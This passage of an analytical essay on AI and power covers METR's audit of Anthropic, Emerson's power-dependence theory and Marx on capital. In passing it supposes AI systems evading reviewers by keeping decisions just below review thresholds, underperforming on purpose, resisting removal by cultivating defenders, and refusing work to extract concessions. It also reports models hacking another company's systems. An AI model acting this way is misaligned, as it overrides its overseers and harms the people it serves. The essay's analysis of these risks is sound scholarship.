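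Somebody also has to audit the company that supervises the AI. METR, a non-profit research group in Berkeley, audited Anthropic in 2026. According to Chan and Huamani, in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, METR had about 11 weeks of internal data and interviews with employees. It estimated that the company's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and thought that help from AI explained much of the speedup. It also warned that messier work might not have sped up as much. In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish says METR also concluded that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own.

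The public learned much less than METR did. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. McCandlish accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing the details would show other developers how to go faster. That may well be right, but everyone else still has to rely on METR's judgement, much as a busy principal relies on her delegate's.

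Good information does not provide control unless someone who has it also has the right to intervene. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold. METR could publish this disagreement, but it had no authority to make Anthropic act on it.

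Dismissal removes a human delegate, and the threat of it makes him behave beforehand. An AI system is easy to remove in principle, provided its owner can manage without it. But the threat of removal would deter it only if it took its own future into account, and a system like that might also have a reason to resist removal. The bad reputation and guilt that keep people away from the vase have no obvious counterpart in an AI system. In the earlier calculation, a penalty worth more than 18 was enough to deter the delegate, but it is unclear what an AI system could lose that would matter that much to it.

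Developers can also change the delegate's target by retraining it, which no employer can do. If retraining moves the target from 10 to 2, the outcome will be 2 even if reversal costs 12. Retraining would be a better remedy than punishment if it worked reliably. But if it appears to work and has moved the target only to 8, a principal who relaxes her supervision as a result may be worse off than before.

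Rival delegates are easy to find, since a second AI system can check the first. If two reviewers each miss one bad decision in ten and their mistakes are independent, both will miss only one in a hundred. If they are copies of the same model, they may miss the same one in ten, and the second review would then make people more confident without catching any more errors. Systems from different developers are safer, though they may have learned from much of the same data. A human official checking a colleague's work at least brings different life experience, so the two may be less likely to make the same mistakes.

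Adding supervisors can weaken the oversight each one provides. Aghion and Tirole point out that when several equal partners share the profit from a project, each has less reason to investigate and may leave it to the others. They also describe how a delegate can play superiors with different aims against one another. An AI system that answers to a developer, a deployer and a user may have room to act unchecked because each leaves the checking to the others, even if it never tries to play them against one another.

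### Slack that serves an end

Whether a delegate has power depends on what determines its decisions as well as how much discretion it has. Suppose there are two AI systems in the one-line model, with a reversal cost of 12, so that the principal never intervenes. The first often misunderstands its instructions, and its decisions land anywhere between −10 and 10. The second always ends up at 10. The principal has lost control over the outcome in both cases. Nobody has gained that control in the first case, because nothing steers the outcome, but something does steer it to 10 in the second.

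Consistency alone does not give a system power. A kitchen scale that always reads ten grams too heavy is consistent, but it has no power over the cook. Once she knows about the error, she can subtract ten grams, and the scale will not counteract her correction. A system with a goal would choose among its alternatives to get the same result another way, as the benefits agent did when it began asking parents for documents they could not obtain.

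This difference should show in how decisions respond to supervision. Suppose the benefits agency starts to review every suspension of more than $500 a month. If the system merely misjudges irregular wages, it will keep making the same suspensions, and the reviewers will catch some of them. If it steers towards lower spending, it may start to issue suspensions of $490, and then of $990 if the agency raises the limit to $1,000. Its decisions would then cluster just below the point where somebody would object, as the delegate's did at 3.

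The pattern would be evidence that the system was pursuing a goal, but not that it had planned anything. Training that penalises whatever reviewers catch will favour behaviour just short of what they would catch, even if nothing in the system represents that limit. How the pattern came about makes little difference to the parents, but it matters more to the people trying to fix it. They can correct an error with better data, but if the system is pursuing a goal, blocking one route may only lead it to take another.

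Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that in September 2026 OpenAI disclosed it had paused some of its training after finding that its models had hacked the systems of another company, Hugging Face. The disclosure is good evidence of slack. Judging whether the hack was also a case of power would require knowing how much it affected Hugging Face and whether the models would have found another way if the first had been closed.

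A defender of the instrument view can object that people chose the goal. The managers told the system to reduce overpayments, and it is reducing payments, so perhaps it is exercising their power more aggressively than they expected. This is sometimes the right description. Aghion and Tirole suggest looking at whom decisions benefit, and if the managers are quietly pleased with the savings and never look into the complaints, the system is serving them well enough. But the description is poor if the managers sincerely forbade the suspensions and got them anyway, because the system is then serving a goal that nobody at the agency holds, even though somebody there wrote it down.

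The defender might reply that the managers could have hired more reviewers, so they kept the power and chose not to use it. They do have power over the arrangement as a whole, at least while they can still afford to change it, which may be difficult if competitors spend less on review. But they didn't control the suspension of a particular parent's payments last Tuesday, because no one at the agency would have noticed it in time to stop it.

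## How reliance on AI creates leverage, and for whom

An owner can threaten to remove an AI system only if she can manage without it. If she can't, anyone able to take it away can make demands of her. In *Power-Dependence Relations* (1962), the sociologist Richard Emerson explained how this kind of need creates power.

### Power as the other party's dependence

Emerson thought it meaningless to call someone powerful without saying over whom. The same person may dominate one acquaintance and defer to another, so power is a property of the relationship, not of either party.

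*Dependence* is how much one party needs what another supplies, given the alternatives. For Emerson, B's dependence on A rises with how much B wants something that A can help or hinder, and falls with how easily B can get it elsewhere. The cost of going elsewhere counts too. A's power over B is the amount of resistance from B that A could overcome if A tried. His central claim is that the two are equal:

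*P*(A over B) = *D*(B on A).

The same holds in reverse, so B's power over A equals A's dependence on B. A's *power advantage* is A's power over B minus B's power over A. When the two are equal, neither party dominates, but two people who need each other desperately can still exert great control over each other.

This power is a potential, so it exists even if A never asks for anything. It shows only when A demands something that B would rather not give. B's need can be for almost anything, "from oil resources to ego-support".

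The parties in Emerson's equation are people or groups, which matters when one side of the relation is a machine. A person with type 1 diabetes needs insulin to live, but insulin has no power over her because it cannot withhold itself. A company that controls the supply has power over her because it can withhold the insulin. The equation therefore shows how much leverage a dependence creates, but not who, if anyone, can use it.

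### A hospital that loses its skills

Suppose an AI system that helps doctors read scans is worth 100 a year to a hospital. The hospital's best alternative is to have the doctors read the scans unaided, which is worth 90. Losing the system would leave the hospital 10 a year worse off, so anyone who could take it away could demand concessions worth up to 10 a year, such as a higher price or access to patient records.

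Over the next few years, the doctors get out of practice and new recruits never learn to read scans alone, so the value of the alternative falls to 20. The same threat now gives the supplier leverage of 80, up from 10, although the system has not improved and the supplier has done nothing. If the system had instead improved to 150 and the alternative to 140, the leverage would have stayed at 10. A system's capabilities are therefore a poor guide to how much leverage it creates.

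Subtracting one value from the other is a simplification, since Emerson left the exact formula for dependence to be found by observation. It also ignores how much notice the supplier must give. If the hospital can retrain its doctors in a year, a supplier who can cut it off tonight can threaten it with much more than one who must give a year's notice, when the hospital would lose little more than the original 10 and the cost of retraining.

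Evidence that skills fade in this way is thin. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how AI affects clinical reasoning, found only one study that tested it directly. In that 2025 study, Budzyń and colleagues looked at four Polish centres that had introduced software to spot growths during colonoscopies, camera examinations of the bowel. They measured how often 19 experienced doctors, working without the software, found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer. The rate fell from 28.4 per cent of 795 procedures in the three months before the software arrived to 22.4 per cent of 648 in the three months afterwards, a drop of 6 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

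The researchers did not assign doctors or patients at random, so a change in the patients, the season or some other trend could explain part of the drop. The study also covered only three months in one country. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025), another small retrospective study, compared six doctors and reported that those who had trained with such software did better in later colonoscopies than those who had trained conventionally. The software may weaken experts' habits yet help beginners form good ones, but neither study is large enough to establish that.

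If the Polish result is right, it is a relative fall of about a fifth, far less than the fall from 90 to 20 in the example. But if the value of the hospital's alternative fell by the same proportion, from 90 to about 71, the supplier's leverage would still nearly triple, from 10 to 29. Leverage can grow this quickly because it starts as a small difference between two large numbers.

A hospital could become dependent on software that hardly helps it. Randomised trials suggested that detection software helps doctors find more adenomas during colonoscopies, but *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* notes that later studies of everyday practice have questioned this. Suppose that doctors' work with the software is worth 90, the same as their unaided work when the hospital bought it. The seller has no leverage at first, because the hospital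 would lose nothing by giving the software up. Once the doctors' unaided work is worth only 71, the hospital would lose 19 by giving it up, even though the software never improved on what the doctors could originally do.

### Four ways to restore the balance

Emerson expected unbalanced relations to be unstable, because having an advantage encourages people to use it. The weaker party can respond by needing the stronger one less or by making the stronger one need it more. Each party's need depends on how much it wants what the other provides and whether it can get that elsewhere, so there are four *balancing operations*.

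| Operation | What changes | What the hospital could do |
|---|---|---|
| Withdrawal | The weaker party wants the benefit less | Stop using AI where it can do without |
| New sources | The weaker party finds the benefit elsewhere | Keep its doctors in practice, or hire a second supplier |
| Giving status | The stronger party wants the relation more | Become the supplier's showcase customer |
| Coalition | The stronger party loses its alternatives | Bargain jointly with other hospitals |

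Anyone can stop using an AI system, but they lose whatever good it was doing. Having another way to get the same work done avoids that loss, but keeping doctors able to do the work themselves costs money every year to guard against a threat that may never come. A second supplier helps little if its product runs on the same developer's model.

Giving status works because prestige can be worth a lot to those who receive it, while those who grant it give up little. A famous teaching hospital could offer a supplier prestige, but a small rural one probably could not, and would do better to join a coalition. If 50 hospitals each provide 2 per cent of a supplier's revenue, none has much leverage over it alone, but together they provide all of its revenue. Emerson's own example of a coalition is organised labour.

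Emerson distinguishes all of these from *cost reduction*, in which the weaker party changes its values so that giving in hurts less. Hospital managers might decide that doctors never needed to read scans unaided, or that patients don't mind who sees their records. Relations with the supplier would improve, but the hospital would be just as exposed to the next demand. Asking customers whether they are happy with an AI product is therefore a poor test of whether they depend on it.

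### OpenAI and Cursor

The hospital's scan reader produces a reading whenever somebody submits a scan. It can't withhold anything, but the supplier can revoke the licence and the cloud company can shut down the servers. If the hospital instead ran a model with published weights on its own computers, it would still depend on the model and might still lose 80 if it stopped working, but no supplier would have leverage from being able to threaten to stop it.

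Developers who used Cursor, a coding tool that offers models from several AI companies, had no such protection in 2026. Elon Musk's SpaceX, which had already absorbed his AI firm xAI, completed its $60 billion purchase of Cursor on 14 August. Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026) announced that the company would give Cursor no future models and would stop supplying its existing ones, with a proposed cut-off date of 12 November. OpenAI said it could not be confident that SpaceX would respect its terms, because Musk's companies had broken its contracts before. Its contract with Cursor allowed OpenAI to cancel within a limited time after a change of ownership.

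OpenAI did not cite any fault in the models' work as a reason, and the models had no say in its decision. Any leverage that Cursor's reliance on the models created belonged to OpenAI.

That leverage may not have been large. The Indian Express' *The SpaceX-Cursor acquisition just cost developers access to OpenAI’s models* (2026) quotes Cursor co-founder Michael Truell as saying that OpenAI's models handled about 5 per cent of Cursor's user traffic. Truell had a reason to play down the loss, but The Next Web's *OpenAI to stop supplying models to Cursor after SpaceX acquisition* (2026) also judged OpenAI's leverage to be weaker than it looked, because Cursor had offered Grok 4.5, a strong model from its new owner, since July. Developers could also have kept using OpenAI's models inside Cursor by paying OpenAI directly, according to Constantin's *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models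 in SpaceX’s Grok Build* (2026).

An average of 5 per cent can still include developers who used nothing else. They had 75 days' notice, under a contract they were not party to. European law gives customers of cloud services a right to switch providers, but The Next Web points out that it does not protect customers whose provider leaves. It is also unsettled whether the law covers AI models.

A company can lose an alternative AI model even when the supplier has no way to withdraw it. Cursor built its Composer 2 model on Kimi K2.5, whose weights the Chinese laboratory Moonshot AI had published and could not recall. But UA.News' *Cursor considers phasing out Chinese AI models* reports that two committees of the US Congress were investigating American companies' use of Chinese AI, and that Cursor told them it would explore phasing such models out.

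On 12 November, OpenAI extended Cursor's access instead of ending it. On 2 December, it announced a new agreement with SpaceX, which had by then renamed the tool Grok Build. The tool would keep OpenAI's models and also get the more capable Astra models. The Standard's *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026) reports that the deal included stronger protections on how customers may use the models and what they produce, and that neither company disclosed the financial terms.

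If the threat of a cut-off won OpenAI those protections, it had real leverage, though outsiders can't tell how much the protections are worth. OpenAI may also have needed the deal. Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face* (2026) relays unconfirmed guesses by the news site TechCrunch, including that OpenAI wanted more revenue before selling shares to the public and that SpaceX hoped to gain OpenAI as a data-centre customer. If these guesses are right, each company had something the other wanted, and Cursor's dependence on OpenAI was only part of what shaped the deal.

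### When the leverage would be the system's own

An AI system would have leverage of its own only if it could refuse selectively, either by serving some people and not others or by withholding its service until somebody met a demand. A system that crashes for everyone may do as much damage as a strike, but there is nobody to bargain with.

People would also have to be unable to override the system's refusal in time, whether by retraining the system, restoring an earlier version or getting the work done some other way. Chatbots are already somewhat selective about which requests they grant. But many of their refusals follow their developer's policy, the developer can change the others by retraining, and a user who is refused can often go to a competitor.

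Leverage of this kind depends on how long an override takes. Suppose the hospital's system could refuse to work, and it stopped reading scans until the managers gave it control of the hospital's payments. At a loss of 80 a year, a week without the system costs the hospital about 1.5. The managers have little reason to give in if the supplier can install an obedient replacement within a week, but they might give in if that would take six months, because the hospital would lose 40.

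Copies of one model have an advantage over human strikers. Hospital workers have to organise before they can refuse together, but a model running in a thousand hospitals might refuse in all of them because every copy responds to the situation in the same way. However, a supplier that managed to retrain the model could replace all thousand copies at once, while an employer has to win over its strikers or hire replacements.

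A system might also do its work badly on purpose and tell no one. That could give it power over the patients by Lazar's test, but not leverage over the hospital, because a threat works only on someone who knows about it.

Anthropic may be a more realistic case than any hospital, since by the company's own measure Claude already leads about a quarter of its research and development. If Anthropic's researchers could no longer do that work themselves, the company would depend on Claude much as the hospital depends on its scan reader. For now, it could presumably go back to an earlier model or work more slowly, so a refusal by Claude would set the company back but would not force it to give in.

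### Attachment to a chatbot

People can depend on a chatbot for company as well as for work. On 7 August 2025, OpenAI released GPT-5 and removed an older model, GPT-4o, from ChatGPT. Many users who thought of GPT-4o as a friend or confidant protested online, some of them in grief. Within about a day, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to bring it back for paying subscribers.

Users who wanted GPT-4o back had leverage over OpenAI because they could cancel their subscriptions. OpenAI also had leverage over them, since only it could restore the model, and it made them pay by restoring it only for subscribers. GPT-4o itself did not use their reliance to get reinstated. It had made no demand of OpenAI, and it could not withhold its company from users who didn't defend it.

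The protest still matters to the holder view because it made GPT-4o harder to remove. In the model of delegation where a principal tolerates whatever is less damaging than reversing it, users' affection for a system makes reversal more damaging. A system could make its own removal harder by identifying users likely to defend it and cultivating them for that purpose. There is no good evidence that GPT-4o did this. A simpler explanation for users' attachment is that OpenAI had trained the system partly on their approval, which favours a warm and agreeable manner. The protection was also temporary, as OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT again in February 2026.

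Protests are evidence about only the most attached users. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used a privacy-preserving tool to look for signs of disempowerment in 1.5 million conversations with Claude. Two of the four authors worked at Anthropic at publication. They define people as *situationally disempowered* to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgments are not authentically their own, or their actions do not fit their values. Because the researchers could rarely see what users did afterwards, they mostly measured the potential for disempowerment.

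The most common severe problem, a serious potential to distort someone's view of reality, appeared in fewer than one in a thousand conversations, or fewer than 1,500 in the sample. Signs of severe vulnerability in the user appeared in about one in 300, or roughly 5,000. In some conversations, users asked Claude for the exact words of romantic messages over 50 to 100 exchanges or more, and seemed to send what it wrote. Others called Claude "Master" and asked its permission for everyday decisions. A few users later regretted sending messages Claude had drafted, saying things like "it wasn't me".

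These rates are low, but chatbots have so many users that even rare problems can affect many people. In a separate set of conversations with user feedback, moderate or severe potential for disempowerment seemed to become more common between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues do not know why, and the mix of users who gave feedback may have changed.

Users also rated such conversations more favorably than average. Emerson's idea of cost reduction would explain this if users had adjusted their values to fit what the chatbot told them, but they may equally have liked being agreed with or being spared a hard decision. Whatever the reason, a company that trains its models on short-term approval may unintentionally encourage the pattern.

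The study does not measure dependence in Emerson's sense, because a single conversation can't show whether the user has a friend she could ask instead. The two approaches can lead to opposite conclusions. Sharma and colleagues say that a navigator who forgets how to steer by the stars but has satellite navigation is not disempowered, because she can still see where she is and go where she wants. In Emerson's sense, though, she now depends on whoever runs the satellites, which makes her easier to threaten even if she has lost nothing so far.

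### Governments and employers that need people less

Dependence also gives ordinary people power over much stronger parties. Governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, and firms need workers. A strike or a tax revolt is a threat to withhold what the firm or government needs.

Emerson uses a story about children to show how such power can disappear. Two children, A and B, have only each other to play with, so they take turns deciding what to play. Then a third child, C, moves into the neighbourhood and befriends A but not B. A now needs B less, and Emerson predicts that A will slowly come to dominate B, perhaps without any of them understanding why.

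An employer could be in A's position, with its workers as B and AI as C. The workers would be no worse at their jobs than before, but the employer would have less to lose if they walked out. In Emerson's story, C has no advantage over A either, because A can always go back to B. According to the theory, an employer has an advantage over both its workers and its AI supplier as long as it can choose between people and AI. It loses its advantage over the supplier once it has dismissed the workers and can't easily get them back, because it is then as dependent as the hospital whose doctors have lost their skills.

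The nearest precedent for governments is the *rentier state*, a term that the economist Hossein Mahdavy applied in 1970 to countries that regularly receive large payments from abroad, typically for oil. If a government gets 80 of every 100 dollars it spends from oil and 20 from taxes, a complete tax revolt would cost it 20 dollars, while a government without oil might lose nearly all its revenue. The theory predicts that citizens of the oil state will have less say.

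The political scientist Michael Ross found support for this in "Does Oil Hinder Democracy?" (2001), which used data on 113 countries from 1971 to 1997. Countries that relied more on oil exports tended to be less democratic, even after he controlled for income and several other factors. He suggested that low taxes and generous spending weakened the demand for accountability, and that oil money also paid for repression. His argument became part of a wider theory of a "resource curse".

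Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo disputed the finding in 2011. Comparing oil states with other countries can mislead, because they differ in many ways besides oil. Haber and Menaldo instead compared countries with their own past, sometimes as far back as the nineteenth century, and found no general tendency for countries to become less democratic as they relied more on oil and minerals. Ross and Jørgen Juel Andersen replied in 2014 that an effect appears from the 1970s, when many governments took control of oil profits that had previously gone to foreign companies.

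If Ross and Andersen are right, the harm comes from oil money that goes straight to the government, not from having oil in the ground. The effect of AI may likewise depend on who collects the gains. A government that owned highly productive AI systems would resemble a rentier state. One funded by taxes from three AI companies would need its citizens' money less but would depend heavily on those companies. Neither outcome has to end in autocracy. Norway was already a stable democracy when it found large oil reserves in 1969, and it has remained one.

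Oil revenue can free a government from depending on taxes, but not from depending on workers and soldiers. Mahdavy's example was Iran, where the Shah's government was funded largely by oil. In late 1978, oil workers went on strike and output collapsed. In February 1979, the army declared itself neutral, and the government fell. People who warn of gradual disempowerment expect AI to reduce a government's dependence on its people in several ways at once, because it could do the work of clerks, oil workers and soldiers as well as bring in revenue. A ruler with such systems could survive the kind of strike and military refusal that brought down the Shah's government, unless the companies that supplied the systems, or the systems themselves, could also refuse.

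## Capital as a power over the people who make it, and the comparison with AI

In a long strike, the workers usually run out of money before their employer does. Emerson would say that the employer has power over them because they depend on him more than he depends on them. More than a century before Emerson, the German philosopher and economist Karl Marx argued that workers are under the power of something they have produced themselves. He meant *capital*, roughly the money, machines and materials that owners use to make more money. If he was right, then long before AI, people had already lost control of something they made, and several writers have used his argument to predict where AI will lead.

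### The worker's own product

Marx wrote in *Economic and Philosophical Manuscripts of 1844* that what labour produces confronts labour as "a power independent of the producer". A weaver, for example, owns none of the cloth she makes. Her employer sells it and spends part of the proceeds on more looms and yarn. She can't weave without a loom, so the more she produces, the more her employer owns of what she needs to earn a living. Marx compares this to religion, in which he thinks people keep less of themselves the more they put into God.

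According to Marx, workers also become estranged from the work itself, because they do it only to satisfy other needs and would avoid it if nothing compelled them. He thought this cut them off from each other and from the free, conscious activity he considered distinctive of human beings.

Marx then asks whose power this is. If the product does not belong to the worker, it must belong to somebody else. He rules out the gods and nature, and concludes that the alien power can only be another human being, the one who owns the product. This is very close to the instrument view, with capital in place of AI. But he adds that the owner is also in a state of alienation, and the manuscript breaks off before he explains how. Elsewhere in the same notes, he writes that an inhuman power rules everything, including the capitalist.

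His claim that workers become poorer the more wealth they produce has not held up. When he wrote this, real wages in Britain had barely risen for decades, but they rose strongly in the second half of the century. But his main complaint doesn't depend on poverty. He says that higher wages would be nothing but better payment for a slave, since workers would still not control what they made or how they made it.

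### Machines and the people who watch them

Marx returned to the subject in 1858, in notebooks later published as the *Grundrisse*. *The Fragment on Machines*, an extract from them, contrasts a hand tool with an automatic factory. A worker directs a hand tool, and the result depends on her skill. In the factory, the skill is in the machinery, and the workers only supervise it and guard against interruptions. They do not understand the science behind its design, and that science acts on them through the machine "as an alien power".

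Marx's *Grundrisse* also describes how work reaches this point. Employers divide a job into simpler and simpler operations until each is so mechanical that a machine can take it over. Marx calls the person who remains a "watchman and regulator" of production. A caseworker who approves an AI system's draft letters at six minutes a file has much the same job.

Marx argues that machinery makes workers dependent only because they work with it as wage-earners, on somebody else's property, so he does not conclude that the machine itself holds the power. In his view, machinery is no more capital by nature than gold is money by nature, and it would be just as useful if it stopped being capital. He makes a related point about profit, borrowing a remark that a road-builder may share profits with the people who use the road, but the road itself cannot. His collaborator Friedrich Engels gave the machine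 a larger role in his argument about the steam engine.

### Value as an "automatic subject"

By the time he published his main work in 1867, Marx was describing capital almost as if it acted by itself. Marx, in *Capital Volume One*, begins with two ways of using money. A peasant sells corn for £3 and buys clothes with it. He wanted clothes, so the process is over once he has them. A merchant buys 2,000 pounds of cotton for £100 and sells it for £110. Marx writes this as

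*M* – *C* – *M*′, where *M*′ = *M* + Δ*M*.

*M* is the money the merchant puts in, *C* is the commodity he buys, and Δ*M* is the extra £10, which Marx calls *surplus-value*. The merchant starts and ends with money, so the only point of the exchange is to end up with more. But £110 is a limited sum, just as £100 was, so he has the same reason to repeat the exchange. Ten rounds at this rate would turn £100 into about £259, and he would still have as much reason to continue.

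Through all these rounds, the same value keeps growing as it changes form, from money to cotton and back. Marx calls this value an "automatic subject" in the German, and a later English translation uses those words. An older translation renders the phrase as "automatically active character". A subject here is whatever persists through the changes and carries the process on, and it does not need a mind. Marx says the owner supplies the mind, and is "capital personified and endowed with consciousness and a will" so far as his only aim is to make the money grow.

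The more defensible reading of this is that the process keeps going in the same direction whoever is in charge, not that money wants things. Even that doesn't follow from the formula alone, because the merchant could take his £110, buy clothes and retire. Marx uses competition to explain why the merchant carries on.

### Why owners cannot simply stop

No one in a market economy decides how much cloth the country should make. Each owner produces privately and finds out afterwards whether the cloth sells and at what price. Marx argues that under these conditions competition subjects every capitalist to "external coercive laws" that force him to keep extending his capital just to preserve it.

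Suppose a hundred owners each make 1,000 bolts of cloth a year. A bolt costs £10 to make and sells for £11, so each owner earns £1,000. Then somebody invents a loom that cuts the cost to £8 a bolt, including the cost of the loom. While few owners have it, the price stays near £11. Once most of them have it, they undercut each other and the price falls to £9. An owner's yearly profit then depends on whether she adopts the loom and how many of the others do.

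| | Most others keep their old looms | Most others buy the new loom |
|---|---|---|
| She buys the new loom | £3,000 | £1,000 |
| She keeps her old looms | £1,000 | −£1,000 |

Buying the loom leaves her £2,000 better off in either case, so she should buy it, and so should every other owner. Once they all have, each earns £1,000, as before. An owner who spent her profits and can't afford the loom loses £1,000 a year until she closes or sells. The survivors have to save for the next invention. The gain goes to people who buy cloth, which now costs £2 less.

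The owner still has a good deal of power over her weavers, but little power to run the mill on different terms. She can dismiss any of them and speed up the looms. But her margin is only £1 a bolt. If she raised wages by £1.50 a bolt out of kindness, she would lose money on every bolt and eventually go out of business, and the weavers would have to look for work with her competitors.

She can also sell the mill and live on the proceeds, which most weavers can't do. That changes her life, but the new owner will face the same prices and make much the same decisions. This is the useful part of Marx's idea that owners are personifications of capital. On Dahl's measure, a single owner among a hundred has almost no power over whether the industry adopts the loom, because it will do so with or without her.

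The example assumes fierce competition. An owner with few competitors could keep a larger margin and spend it on wages or on herself. Marx calls the owner's division of profit between spending and reinvestment "his deliberate act", though he notes that some luxury becomes a business necessity because it helps owners get credit. AI companies also have some choice despite competition. OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra shows that a leading developer can withstand a delay, though not that it could withstand stopping altogether.

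Owners who can't stop on their own can sometimes ask a government to stop them all. In 1863, 26 pottery firms in Staffordshire, including Josiah Wedgwood and Sons, petitioned for a law to restrict child labour because they thought no agreement among manufacturers could do it. Parliament extended the Factory Acts to potteries the following year. A law like that changes the figures in the table for every firm at once, so the country could still make a decision that competition had kept each firm from making alone.

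### Class power or impersonal domination

Marxists disagree about whether capital's power belongs to its owners. On the *class reading*, it belongs to the owners as a group, who control what everyone else needs to live. On the *impersonal reading*, the market dominates owners too, and the owners' power over workers is only part of capital's power.

The Danish philosopher Søren Mau has tried to combine the two. Mau (2021) takes the title *The Mute Compulsion of Economic Relations* from a passage in which Marx explains why employers seldom need violence. A feudal lord had to threaten peasants because they had land and could feed themselves without him. Wage workers have no such land, so they can leave any particular employer, but they can't leave employers as a class without losing their livelihood. Unpaid parents and carers are in a similar position, since they usually depend on someone else's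 wage.

Mau distinguishes this *economic power* from violence, which works on people's bodies, and from ideology, which works on how they see the world. Economic power works indirectly, by changing the surroundings people depend on to live. A government that closed the last public path to a well could make people pay for water without threatening anyone.

The historian Moishe Postone gives the best-known version of the impersonal reading in *Time, labor, and social domination* (1993). He argues that the domination central to capitalism comes from labour itself, not simply from markets and private property. In a society where people work to obtain what others make, everyone has to keep up with the normal pace. A hand-loom weaver who takes two hours to make what a power loom produces in one will be paid as if she had worked for one. No employer sets that pace, and replacing her employer would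 not remove it.

Workers could therefore take over the factories and still be under capital's power. *After Marxism*, Jay's review of the book, quotes Postone's view that overcoming alienation means abolishing capital as a "self-grounding, self-moving Subject". A fairer distribution of what industry produces would not be enough.

Other Marxists think Postone leaves out the people who fight over capital. Workers' Liberty, a British socialist group, disputes his claim that a working-class victory would not bring socialism, though it quotes him as accepting that workers' struggles have made capitalism more democratic and humane. Another critical review, *Moishe Postone's Time, labour and social domination*, objects that he makes class struggle a side issue in an almost mechanical development. The complaint is reasonable, because laws against child labour and limits on working hours are hard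 to explain if capital's movement is as independent of people as Postone's language suggests.

Mau argues that neither kind of domination can be reduced to the other. Markets could not rule everybody's life unless most people had to sell their labour, so the impersonal domination of markets depends on class. But separating workers from land and tools would not by itself produce competing firms, because society could organise production in some other way. Competition divides owners, who fight over shares of the profit, but it also unites them, because the pressure each puts on the others makes all of them drive their workers harder.

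Protean (2023), introducing an extract from Mau's later book, says that workers and their bosses are both subject to capital's domination. That is true in the cloth example, but not equally so. An owner who fails may have to become a worker, while a worker who fails may not be able to pay his rent. In Lazar's terms, the degree of the power differs greatly even if its source is the same.

The class reading fits the instrument view because it makes capital a resource that some people use against others. The impersonal reading describes effects that no single agent decides, and these count as power only if structures can hold power. Neither reading shows that capital chooses among alternatives, which Lazar's test requires of a holder of power. Owners make all the choices, and competition removes owners who choose differently.

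### *Inhuman Power* and its successors

*Inhuman Power* (2019), by Dyer-Witheford, Kjøsen and Steinhoff, is the fullest attempt to apply these ideas to AI, and takes its title from the phrase in the 1844 notes. It describes AI as a new kind of machine that Marx could not have anticipated, because it increasingly approaches human abilities to perceive and reason, at least within narrow domains. The machines Marx knew still needed a watchman, a job that a machine with these abilities might also do.

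Dyer-Witheford and colleagues argue that AI on its present course is a weapon for capital, and that it could eventually make human beings unnecessary to capitalism unless a communist revolution prevents this. They take seriously the possibility that a machine as versatile as a person could produce surplus-value, which in Marx's theory comes only from human labour. Capital might then keep growing without human workers. This departs from Marx, who wrote in the fragment on machines that direct labour would become subordinate but remain indispensable.

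They also disagree with more hopeful Marxists. DigiLabour's *Dyer-Witheford*, an interview with one of them, notes that the book criticises both liberal views of AI and the "autonomist" tradition, whose followers often expect workers' growing technical knowledge to free them from capital. James Steinhoff tested that expectation in *Automation and Autonomy* (2021), for which he interviewed workers and managers at AI companies. He concluded that the people who build AI remain firmly under capital's control. Their skills should give them a better chance than other workers of freeing themselves from their employers, so this is fairly strong evidence against the autonomists, though it is weak evidence on whether capital could do without workers altogether.

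That possibility was distant in 2019. It is less distant now that Claude, by Anthropic's own measure, leads about a quarter of the company's research and development. But a firm that needs fewer researchers still needs people to build its data centres and buy its products, and the argument in *Inhuman Power* holds only if AI replaces people nearly everywhere.

Mau's account of how capital entrenches itself also applies to AI, though AI is at a much earlier stage. In his reading of Marx, owners first take over an existing way of working, which workers could easily resume on their own. Later, owners reorganise the work so thoroughly that nobody can do it outside the owners' workplaces. The hospital whose doctors forgot how to read scans went through the same change. Mau calls the resulting power circular because exercising it helps produce it. He adds that worldwide supply chains make it harder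 to break with capitalism, because people would have to act on a much larger scale. An attempt to slow AI in one country would face a similar difficulty.

Contributors to online forums about AI have reached a similar conclusion without using Marx. They describe capitalism as a form of cultural evolution, in which firms try different business plans, and the profitable plans survive and are copied by other firms. If relying on AI is more profitable than relying on people, more firms will do it, and human influence will shrink with each round of copying. On this view, gradual disempowerment is the next stage of a process that began long before AI.

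One advantage of this argument over Marx's is that it doesn't require owners to understand the pressure they are under. If the hundred cloth makers had each tossed a coin to decide whether to buy the loom, the ones who bought it would still be the ones in business ten years later. But selection needs many competitors and frequent failures, and only a handful of companies build the most capable AI. Selection also favours whatever is profitable under the existing rules, so under a law that made firms liable for decisions no human had reviewed, it would favour firms with human reviewers. Some who discuss the evolutionary argument rightly warn against saying that capitalism or evolution "wants" anything, since that treats a pattern of survival as an agent with a plan.

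### Where the comparison holds and where it fails

Competition can make people lose control of AI in the same way that it made the mill owners lose control of their industry. The figures in the table would be the same if the new loom were an AI agent that handled insurance claims without human reviewers and cut the cost of a claim from £10 to £8. Every firm would have a reason to drop its reviewers, even if all the firms would prefer an industry in which everybody kept them.

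However, the loom only weaves, so its owner knows what it will do, whereas an insurer that drops its reviewers may no longer know how the agent decides. We can therefore use Marx's mechanism to explain why people might hand over control, but not to determine whether the agent would use that control for an end of its own.

Capital also depends on people. They sign the contracts and repair the looms, and by Marx's account even capital's "consciousness and a will" are the owner's. Workers can strike, and owners can support a law that binds them all. These actions are hard to organise, but if enough people took part, the process would stop, because it consists of what people do. In Emerson's terms, capital's dependence on people gives them power over it, though they seldom manage to use that power together.

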